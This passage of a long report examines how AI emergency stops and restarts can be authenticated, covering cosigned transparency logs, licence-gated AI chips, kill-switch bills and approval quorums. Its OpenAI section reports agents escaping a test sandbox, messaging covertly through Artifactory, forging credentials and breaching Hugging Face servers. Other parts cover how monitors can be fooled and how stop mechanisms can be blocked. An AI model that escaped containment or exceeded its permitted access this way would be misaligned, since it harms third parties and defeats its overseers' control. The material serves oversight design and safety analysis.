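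The remedy is independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed and requests a consistency proof before adding its signature, called a cosignature, to a newer one. An honest witness therefore cosigns only one history of the log. Agents accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have cosigned it. Witnesses don't check whether entries are legitimate, so they will cosign a log that contains a forged restart command.

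If agents require cosignatures from $q$ of $n$ witnesses, two conflicting histories need $2q$ cosignatures in total, so at least $2q - n$ witnesses have to sign both. With two of three, one corrupt witness is enough for a split view. With four of five, an attacker must corrupt three witnesses, but agents cannot accept any new tree head if two witnesses are offline.

### Logs and witnesses in 2026

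Few witnesses are ready for emergency use. In April 2026 Google offered witnesses for development and staging but was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that has uptime monitoring but doesn't page anyone if it fails. A company that wanted cosigned restarts would probably have to recruit its own witnesses, such as an auditor, a large customer and a university.

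Certificate Transparency logs are moving from their original design to newer "static" logs. In the original design, a log immediately returns a signed promise to add a submitted certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains that several important logs missed that deadline. Running the old logs also cost Let's Encrypt close to seven figures a year in cloud services, and people who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. Static logs publish the tree as ordinary files that are easy to copy. They also add each certificate to the tree before returning the signed reply, so the reply no longer depends on work the log has yet to do.

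Let's Encrypt began preferring static logs for its certificates on March 27, 2026, while several other large authorities still relied on the older kind, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. Static logs have had failures too. A software bug put incorrect data into a log run by the operator IPng, which had to retire it in September 2025 and start a replacement. Chrome rejected Cloudflare's static logs because they were intermittently unavailable, as Cloudflare's Luke Valenta explained in the mailing-list thread *Static CT Logs*.

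*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, makes logging part of issuing a certificate. An authority first adds an entry to its own log, then collects cosignatures, and finally assembles the certificate from the inclusion proof and the cosignatures. The main aim is to reduce the data sent, because signatures that resist quantum computers would add at least 7,260 bytes to each connection under the present system.

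Chrome's test rules require two cosignatures, one from the authority and one from a mirror, which is a witness that also keeps a full copy of the log (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). One mirror is a low quorum because a dishonest authority could show different histories to two mirrors, and browsers might accept both until someone compared the copies. An earlier experiment by Chrome and Cloudflare used no outside witnesses or mirrors, according to slides from transparency.dev, so it provides little evidence of how reliable they would be.

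Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public use for early 2027 and a wider opening for the third quarter. Cloudflare also planned to start issuing in early 2027, but *Cloudflare ускоряет переход на постквантовую защиту интернета* (2026), a December article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the company has started early.

### Three rules for logging a command

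Niels Möller, a developer of the signature log Sigsum, considers a machine that decides whether to accept an update "or some other requested action" on the basis of an inclusion proof and cosignatures. A stop command could be such an action. The refund company could choose among three rules:

| Rule | Delay before the agents obey | If the log is down | If an attacker controls the log |
|---|---|---|---|
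| Log before acting | Seconds, for the new entry and the cosignatures | The command has no effect | The attacker can block a command, but can't hide one without corrupt witnesses |
| Act on a signed promise to log | One exchange with the log, usually under a second | The command has no effect | The attacker can block a command, or promise to log it and never do so |
| Act first and log within a deadline | None | The agents obey and the record waits | The attacker can delay or suppress the record, but can't block the command |

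At the earlier loss of $10,000 an hour, waiting five seconds for the log costs about $14, but waiting through an outage would cost far more. Chrome expects test logs to be available at least 99% of the time, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month. If the emergency began at the start of a 7.2-hour outage and the agents had to wait for the log, the company would lose $72,000.

If a log is unavailable 1% of the time, adding a second one run by someone else would reduce the chance that both are unavailable to 0.01%, provided they failed independently. But an attacker who wants the agents to keep running would make both logs fail at the same time. Since anyone may read a public log, the attacker could try to overload both with ordinary downloads.

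An agent that acts on a promise doesn't have to wait for cosignatures, but it still depends on the log. Somebody also has to collect the promises from the agents later and check that the promised entries appear in the log. An intruder with the log's signing key could issue promises for restarts that are never published. Each promise would be evidence of the fraud, but an agent that the intruder had already restarted might hold the only copy.

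Halting the agents before the command is logged works only if the sender isn't responsible for the logging, since a thief who sends a false stop would skip it. The program that controls the agents should halt them, store the command and keep submitting it until the log accepts it. Mih (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in a draft standard for such records. An operator keeps a local log and sends signed summaries of it to witnesses, who check that each summary extends the previous one.

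If the deadline passes, the agents must stay stopped. If they restarted, an attacker could cancel a genuine stop by blocking the log. A missed deadline should alert people outside the company.

### Why stops and restarts need different rules

For a stop, acting first is the best of the three rules, because a stop is urgent and making the agents wait for a log adds another way for it to fail. As with the trains, a restart can face stricter checks because it can usually wait. The agents should demand an inclusion proof and cosignatures before they resume. If the log is down for seven hours, customers wait longer for their refunds. A hospital might not be able to wait that long and would need a second log that its agents already trust.

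Logging restarts first also lets the company add a waiting period. For example, the agents could resume only after the restart had been in the log for ten minutes. An automated monitor could telephone the keyholders as soon as the entry appeared, and any keyholder who had not approved the restart could cancel it with a new stop command. For this to work, the agents would have to accept a stop for an epoch that had not yet begun. With this delay, the log could help prevent a false restart, but only if a keyholder answered within the ten minutes.

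A log can't prevent the first false stop, because a stop can't be delayed while someone checks its entry. Valsorda, the cryptographer who proposed the static log format, describes a log as a way for its operator to stake its reputation in exchange for time to check the entries later. A false stop does its harm before that check, but the entry would show which key the thief used, so the company could revoke it before a second attempt.

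The log would also make it difficult for an executive or official to restart a halted system secretly, because the agents would refuse a restart command that had no public entry. If the entry includes each keyholder's separate signature, it proves whose keys were used to approve the restart, and neither the keyholders nor the company can later remove it.

Agents could also read the log to find a stop command that an attacker had blocked. But this kind of tree offers no short proof that an entry is absent, so each agent would have to read every new entry. An attacker who blocks the stop command can also block access to the log. But *RFC 9162* requires a log to sign a tree head with a new timestamp at regular intervals, even when there are no new entries, so an agent could halt when its latest tree head is too old, as it would when an all-clear expires.

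### What an attacker learns from the log

Publishing a stop command shows an attacker that the company has noticed something. If the company had to log the command before sending it to the agents, an intruder controlling some of the refund agents would get a few seconds' warning, perhaps enough to send a last batch of payments. Sending the command first removes most of that advantage, but the intruder might still control agents it had not reached. The log entry could also reveal which fault the company had found, which would help someone attack another company with the same software.

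The company could publish only a hash of the command and disclose the command later, say after 30 days. The hash prevents the company from changing the command in the meantime. The hashed data should also include a long random number, because otherwise an attacker could hash every plausible command, such as "stop agent 1" to "stop agent 400" for the current epoch, and see which one matched.

Merkle Tree Certificates already use hashes in a similar way, though to save space. Their logs contain only a hash of each website's public key, and a site owner who finds an unfamiliar hash can tell without seeing the key that the certificate is unauthorized. The refund company's keyholders could recognize the hashes of their own commands and investigate any others. Outsiders could not check the commands until the company disclosed them.

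The appearance of a new hash still shows that something has happened. To hide the timing, the company could publish one hash every minute, nearly all of them for empty messages. That would add 525,600 entries a year, and an inclusion proof in a log of that size would take at most 20 hashes. The company would later have to disclose the empty messages too, or readers could not tell them from commands it was hiding.

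A log also cannot force the company to disclose anything. If the 30 days pass without disclosure, readers know that an entry's content is missing but not whether it was a stop, a restart or an empty message. An auditor who received the full command at the start could tell them, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. A complete halt would not stay secret for long anyway, because customers would notice, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to notify users of an ordered stop as far as practicable. Delayed disclosure therefore makes more sense for a narrow stop that customers might not notice. There is less reason to delay disclosure of a restart, because the waiting period is useful only if the keyholders can see what they are being asked to let through.

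## AI chips that run only while licensed

When an agent is designed to halt once its all-clear expires, software enforces that rule, and anyone who controls the server can change the software. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed building a similar rule into AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Each chip would need a licence, which is a signed, short-lived permission to run. The issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its licence.

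### A licence for each chip

The proposal to make AI chips run only while licensed began as a way to fight smuggling. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but an export rule can't switch off a chip that has already been smuggled across the border. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current.

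Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of this idea, called offline licensing, which a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update:

1. Each chip has a unique ID that the owner can read but can't easily change. Otherwise one licence could unlock thousands of chips.
2. A counter on the chip records how many clock cycles it runs.
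3. The owner sends the regulator the IDs of the chips that need licences, by email if necessary, so the chips need no internet connection.
4. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. In case someone steals the regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group.
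5. The chip checks the signature and the ID, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then stores the number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz would use up in 6.8 days. Switching the chip off forfeits whatever is left of the licence in use, but the owner can save licences that the chip hasn't started. An owner who had saved ten could run the chip for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its old ones. An expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back.

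### When silence is the stop

An authority can stop these chips by withholding licences, without having to get a message through to them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop command. An owner who blocks licences only halts their own chips. But an outsider who jams the connection, or knocks the signing service offline, can cause a false stop.

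Suppose a data centre's chips have 24-hour licences and receive new ones every six hours. If the authority stops issuing licences just after a renewal, the chips run for another 24 hours. If the signing service fails just before a renewal, the current licences still have 18 hours left, so an outage of up to that length won't stop the chips.

The figures were similar for the refund company's all-clear, but the company could also send a stop command directly, and the expiry mattered only if someone blocked that command. If a data centre's owner won't cooperate, the authority can only refuse to renew the licence and wait for it to expire. The chips receive no renewal during a refusal or an outage, so they keep running through both in the same way. A data centre that can survive an 18-hour outage will run for at least 18 hours after the authority decides to stop it.

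| Licence length | Renewed every | Time a stop takes | Outage the chips always survive | Licences a second for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 to 90 days | 60 days | 0.04 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 18 hours | 4.6 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 to 4 hours | 3 hours | 28 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 111 |

With one-hour licences, a signing outage as long as Google Cloud's in June 2025 (up to two hours and 40 minutes) would halt every chip. Chips with four-hour licences would keep running through an outage of that length, but not through one as long as Facebook's in 2021. With 24-hour licences, chips would keep running through both, but faulty refund agents that lose $10,000 an hour could lose $240,000 before their chips halted. A day's delay matters less if the aim is to interrupt a training run that lasts for months.

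Short licences also use up the chip's memory faster. To prevent an owner from reusing a licence, Petrie would record licence numbers in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and had to be renewed every six hours, 100 fuses would last 25 days.

In Petrie's alternative, the chip puts a random challenge in each licence request, so it needs no permanent record. However, the request has to leave the building, which is awkward for a data centre that stays offline to protect its models. For such sites, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests data diodes, which let licences in and nothing out. A diode would also block the challenge, so the operator would need a separate, carefully guarded way to send it.

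### Who signs, and who can refuse

Petrie and colleagues go well beyond offline licensing. They propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data and instructions going in and out. It could require a licence and enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. The rules could be set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

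Licensing turns the usual quorum around. Signatures now keep the chips running, so if a licence needs $k$ of $n$ signers, stopping the chips takes $n - k + 1$ refusals. With five signers:

| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys that keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that no government acting alone could disable a rival's chips. But under this scheme a single dissenting state, or anyone who stole one state's key, could keep chips running after every other state had agreed to stop them.

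Changing the rules requires a firmware update, which a quorum must also approve. In the code in *Technical Options*, the guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against a list of authorized signers. It counts each signer only once and accepts the update when it has $k$ valid signatures. An update can change $k$ or the list itself, so a quorum could remove the other signers. Each licence also states the oldest firmware version it will work with, because otherwise owners could avoid stricter rules by keeping old firmware.

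Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement requires all approvers, each probably a major state or bloc, to sign new rules. Each version of the rules would last perhaps three months, after which the chips would lock. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so that no single state could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

The extension creates a loophole that would let two of three blocs publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and won't produce two that conflict, but they leave the details to further research.

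They also consider a voting system in which new rules need $k$ of $n$ votes. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, which they put at $n - k$, but blocking takes $n - k + 1$. If seven of ten votes are needed, a state with three votes cannot block a rule, because the other seven votes are enough to pass it.

### What exists in silicon

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for licensing. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip, which Petrie cites, describes a device that checks the firmware before the chip starts and prevents a return to older versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that robust firmware-based licensing would take about six months to develop.

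He expected a licence check to be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because the check doesn't have to recognize what the chip is computing. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model of card. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could let owners run unlicensed chips for as long as they avoided the next update.

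Protection against physical attack is much less advanced, even though a smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time to attack it. Commercial security designs for AI chips do not cover physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Two and a half years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gave the same range for tamper resistance against states and still listed a tamper-resistant AI chip module as a project for someone to take on.

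*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip to make them harder to bypass. A flaw in the blocks could halt a properly licensed chip, though according to the paper, ordinary chip-testing methods should keep that risk down. Even after the design is finished, manufacturing the new chips would take years, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer.

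The licence check should take very little time or chip area. In an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a module that disables or slows a GPU when it receives a valid 64-byte command. Checking the command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 0.8 microseconds at 1.7 gigahertz. The cryptographic circuit took up less than a millionth of the chip's area.

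These figures don't show that a secure off switch would be cheap. Forzani verified the module in hardware-description code for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, not in a manufactured data-centre chip. The area figure covers the cryptography but not any tamper-proof enclosure, which is the difficult part. The module also uses a shared secret key instead of signatures from a quorum, so it has the same weakness as a MAC.

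Forzani's module also waits for a stop command, which an owner could block. To hide the command, Forzani encoded it in ordinary-looking sentences that only a full run of a language model could decode. But the sentences were unusual enough for a statistical test to detect them.

Enforcing rules about what a chip computes would take more computing power than checking a licence. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all the traffic between H100s, so that guarantee processors could trust each other's messages, would take about 3% of the chips' computing power. Encrypting all the traffic to their memory would take about 11%.

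Nvidia's Sentry, the automatic quarantine announced in September 2026, needs no licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it as working from separate hardware. Even if Sentry responds within milliseconds, as Nvidia claims, it gives a regulator no way to stop an agent that stays within its permitted boundary.

### A prize for thieves and governments

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches, which he called a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected back doors in its chips. But others share the worry. Whitwam, in *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, adds that repressive governments could use them to shut down projects they dislike.

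A thief with the licence key could keep smuggled chips running. In Petrie's design, the thief could also cause a false stop by signing a licence with the highest possible number and an allowance of one cycle. A chip that accepted it would halt almost at once and then reject every genuine licence as old. The Update Framework guards against this kind of attack, called a fast-forward attack. If the chip had recorded the number in fuses, nobody could reverse the stop. However, the thief would still have to get the false licence to each chip, and the chip could reject any number that was far too high.

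Nvidia already has to protect a comparably valuable key, the one that signs its firmware. Anyone who stole that key could make malicious firmware look genuine. This weakens Reber's argument, but licensing would still add a new danger, because an outage of the licensing service could stop the chips. Today's chips keep running if Nvidia's signing service goes down.

CNAS replies that licensing does not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system could be abused. They would exclude personal devices, perhaps let small clusters of chips run without a licence, and require several states to approve new rules. They also argue that governments would impose some form of control anyway if they came to see AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

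Shared control addresses well the fear that one government will abuse the switch, but only if it is in place from the start. CNAS and Petrie propose using the switch first to enforce US export controls, where a single government would probably decide who gets a licence. Letting small clusters run without a licence would protect their users from political pressure, but any security flaw in that exemption would be hard to fix, because the licensing authority couldn't force owners to install an update.

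### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to these proposals, is about tracking chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and that this version did not require manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cited a congressional press release that described location verification as a requirement.

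A bill in the US Congress would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package. That week, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the US to install software that can track its chips' locations.

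Tracking could show that 1,000 chips had left the data centre that bought them, and the government could then investigate the buyer, but the chips would keep running. Under a licensing scheme, the government could withhold the chips' next licences, and they would stop running when their current ones expired.

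## Frontier AI developers in 2026: who may stop what, and on whose approval

Chip licensing is still a proposal, so stopping a model quickly depends on the company that runs it. In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its own agents after they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The delay occurred because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks without recognizing how serious they were, not because stop commands were forged or blocked.

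### How OpenAI stopped its agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. They could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

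A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory with traffic, and it went down. This time the responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

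The decision to restart may have mattered more than the decision in June to let the run continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A rule requiring anyone who approves a restart to see every earlier alert first would have shown them that information. Stopping the June run alone might not have prevented the attack, because agents in later runs found new flaws in the rebuilt service.

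Staff acted fairly quickly once they understood the problem. A new alert arrived on July 19. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They then blocked all ExploitGym runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume.

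Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind most of the attack, but on July 29 OpenAI found another version still running. Even an authenticated stop command would have missed that version, because no one had listed it.

The agents stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material left over from that attack and did the same. They also reached access tokens for the service where OpenAI stores secrets. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, but agents with that much access might have been able to use or disable any stop tool that relied on the same credentials.

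### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In August OpenAI announced a new rule for its most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

The monitoring works in stages, starting with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and check the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company requires it for reinforcement learning (training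 by trial and error) and evaluations whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer model Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

The 30 minutes begin only when the teams receive the page. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so a pause could come an hour after the activity surfaces. The July attack sometimes moved faster than that. At 4:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face server disclosed its internal settings to an agent, and by 5:04 Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board.

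OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the system would notice a different one. The system also depends partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including Anthropic's, that found such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

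OpenAI's rule does not specify what happens when the three teams disagree. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a genuine alarm, independently of the others. If any one team can force a pause, the agents keep running in 0.1% of genuine cases. That rises to 2.8% if two teams can overrule the third, and to 27% if any one team can dismiss the alarm alone. Under the first arrangement, a single refusal stops the work, as with a chip licence that needs every signature.

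According to OpenAI's technical report, the company still had to clarify decision rights, including the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve their return. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and a board committee provides oversight. The teams that receive the page make the 30-minute decision.

### Stopping without a person

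OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. If it paged five people at the night-time odds used earlier, about 3.1% of the time nobody would answer, and the evaluation would stop instead of continuing unsupervised. That is a sensible default here, because a false stop means little more than having to rerun the evaluation.

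The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes OpenAI's long-term goal as fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, with no person involved, and less drastic responses to milder ones. OpenAI told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui about the work in a letter on September 2. Casar had led a group of 31 lawmakers who asked for details of the July incident, including internal logs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not provide the logs.

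An automatic stop needs no keyholder, so nobody can steal a key or withhold approval. Engineers instead have to protect the rules and data the system relies on, as they do for a rocket that destroys itself when it crosses a preset limit. For example, an attacker could plant text in a document that makes any agent that reads it look dangerous to the monitor. The monitor would then order a false stop, even though nobody had forged a command.

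Honest mistakes would probably be more common. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would cause ten false stops a day. If there were one real emergency a month, that would be about 300 false stops for each real one. Researchers could tolerate that in evaluations, but a hospital that relied on the model would need each automatic stop to affect very little, perhaps a single session.

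### What Anthropic and Google have published

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim leaves open who could order a stop. It also deserves some caution, since Axios noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

Anthropic had already made more specific commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to prepare and practise procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework assigned internal councils to review the company's plans for models that approach dangerous capabilities. Neither commitment specifies how many people must approve an emergency stop or how a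 machine should check their approval.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as a way to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. According to Arab 48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), Lieu also cited the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's complaint that the industry has an accelerator but no brake.

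The text introduced in the US House of Representatives covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Each company would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely.

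The bill also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring more gradual measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The company would carry out any stop itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. An attacker who forged an order would therefore still have to deceive the company's staff. If the government had a switch connected directly to the servers, a thief who gained control of it could stop them without deceiving anyone at the company.

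The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident qualifies if a system has interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden its actions from a monitor or escaped its developer's control, even if no harm resulted. The bill also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, though Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The attack helped prompt the bill, but lawyers could plausibly disagree about whether the bill would have applied to it.

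A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to decide, and no response counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Because the order stays in force during review, a mistaken one could keep a model offline for five days even if the company objected at once. The text does not specify when an order expires or what the company must do before restarting.

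Once the company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department has to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Verification might have revealed the version of the model that OpenAI missed. Confirmation could also expose a forged order, because the secretary would receive confirmation of an order nobody had issued. But by then the model would be offline, and a company that replied to the forger's email would send its confirmation to the forger. It would be safer for the company to check with the department before acting on an order, through a contact agreed in advance.

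A company would probably have time to check an order briefly before obeying it. It has to act "as soon as practicable", and it gets a hearing before any fine. The department would also have to consider the company's good-faith efforts when setting the amount. These provisions reduce the pressure to obey immediately, but the company would learn only later whether the department accepted the delay.

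The bill as introduced has no rule for authenticating orders or for protecting the shutdown capability from a thief or a dishonest employee. The department could add both in the rules it must write or in its voluntary standards. The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law and the standards within 180, so companies might have to build the capability before they see any advice on securing it.

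### Other laws and proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. On September 16 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed up the bill through unanimous consent, which any senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

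Giving the switch to the company removes the risk of a forged government order, but it doesn't help if the company's own staff misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's did in June. The federal order in Lieu's bill could overrule such a misjudgement, but only if the government knew about the problem. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack five days after the first break-in, and OpenAI connected its agents to it four days later.

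Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about this power, so it is unknown whether the Commission has used it. The research model behind most of the July attack was never on the market, so a recall would not have stopped it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The experts who advised the state the following year recommended keeping the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

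### Matching approval to the size of the stop

OpenAI's planned tools and Lieu's bill both allow stops of different sizes, but neither comes with a rule for who must approve each one. An invented provider can illustrate such a rule. It has three models and 10,000 business customers, including the refund company. Operators are on duty day and night, and five senior officers are on call.

| What stops | Who must approve | Deadline for approvals | Stop expires after | Full restart |
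|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The monitor or one operator | None | 30 minutes | One operator |
| One customer | One operator | None | 4 hours | Two operators |
| One model | Two of five officers | 10 minutes | 24 hours | Three of five officers |
| The whole provider | Three of five officers | 30 minutes | 24 hours | Four of five officers, one model at a time |

A single operator's stop takes effect immediately and alerts colleagues, like break-glass access. Larger stops need more approvals because a false one harms more people. The officers have until the deadline to respond, and they need a fallback in case they miss it.

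As a fallback, if only one approval is missing at the deadline, the affected models switch to a restricted mode in which they can answer questions but can't use tools. The refund agents could then draft refunds but not pay them. At the night-time odds given earlier, the provider fails to get the two of five approvals needed to stop one model 19% of the time, but it fails to get even one only 3.1% of the time, so restricted mode covers most of these failures. However, a thief with one officer's key could take away one model's tools, though not stop the model completely.

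Stops also expire into restricted mode, not normal service. Expiry limits the harm from a forgotten false stop, while a full restart still needs approval. The officers can renew a stop before it expires, and 24 hours always includes a full working day in which to reach them. Restricted mode doesn't protect against danger from what the model writes, so in those cases the officers should be able to order a stop that doesn't expire. A stop that carries out a government order should stay in force until the government lifts it.

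### Many small stops

A thief with one operator's key could stop customers one after another, though not the whole provider with a single command. At one command a second, stopping all 10,000 customers would take less than three hours, and a program could do it much faster.

The provider therefore has to count all the stops in force. It could let each operator keep up to 0.2% of the provider's traffic stopped at any time, equivalent to 20 average customers, and require a second operator's approval for anything more. The provider should measure the limit in traffic because a few customers may account for most of it. Each customer's stop expires after four hours, so the thief could still stop a new group six times a day and disrupt about 120 customers. The operator's colleagues receive an alert about each stop, so they would have been alerted long before then.

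If all the operators shared one limit on stops made without a second approval, a thief with a stolen key could use it up by stopping harmless customers. An honest operator would then need a second approval to stop a dangerous one. With separate limits, the thief can exhaust only the stolen key's limit.

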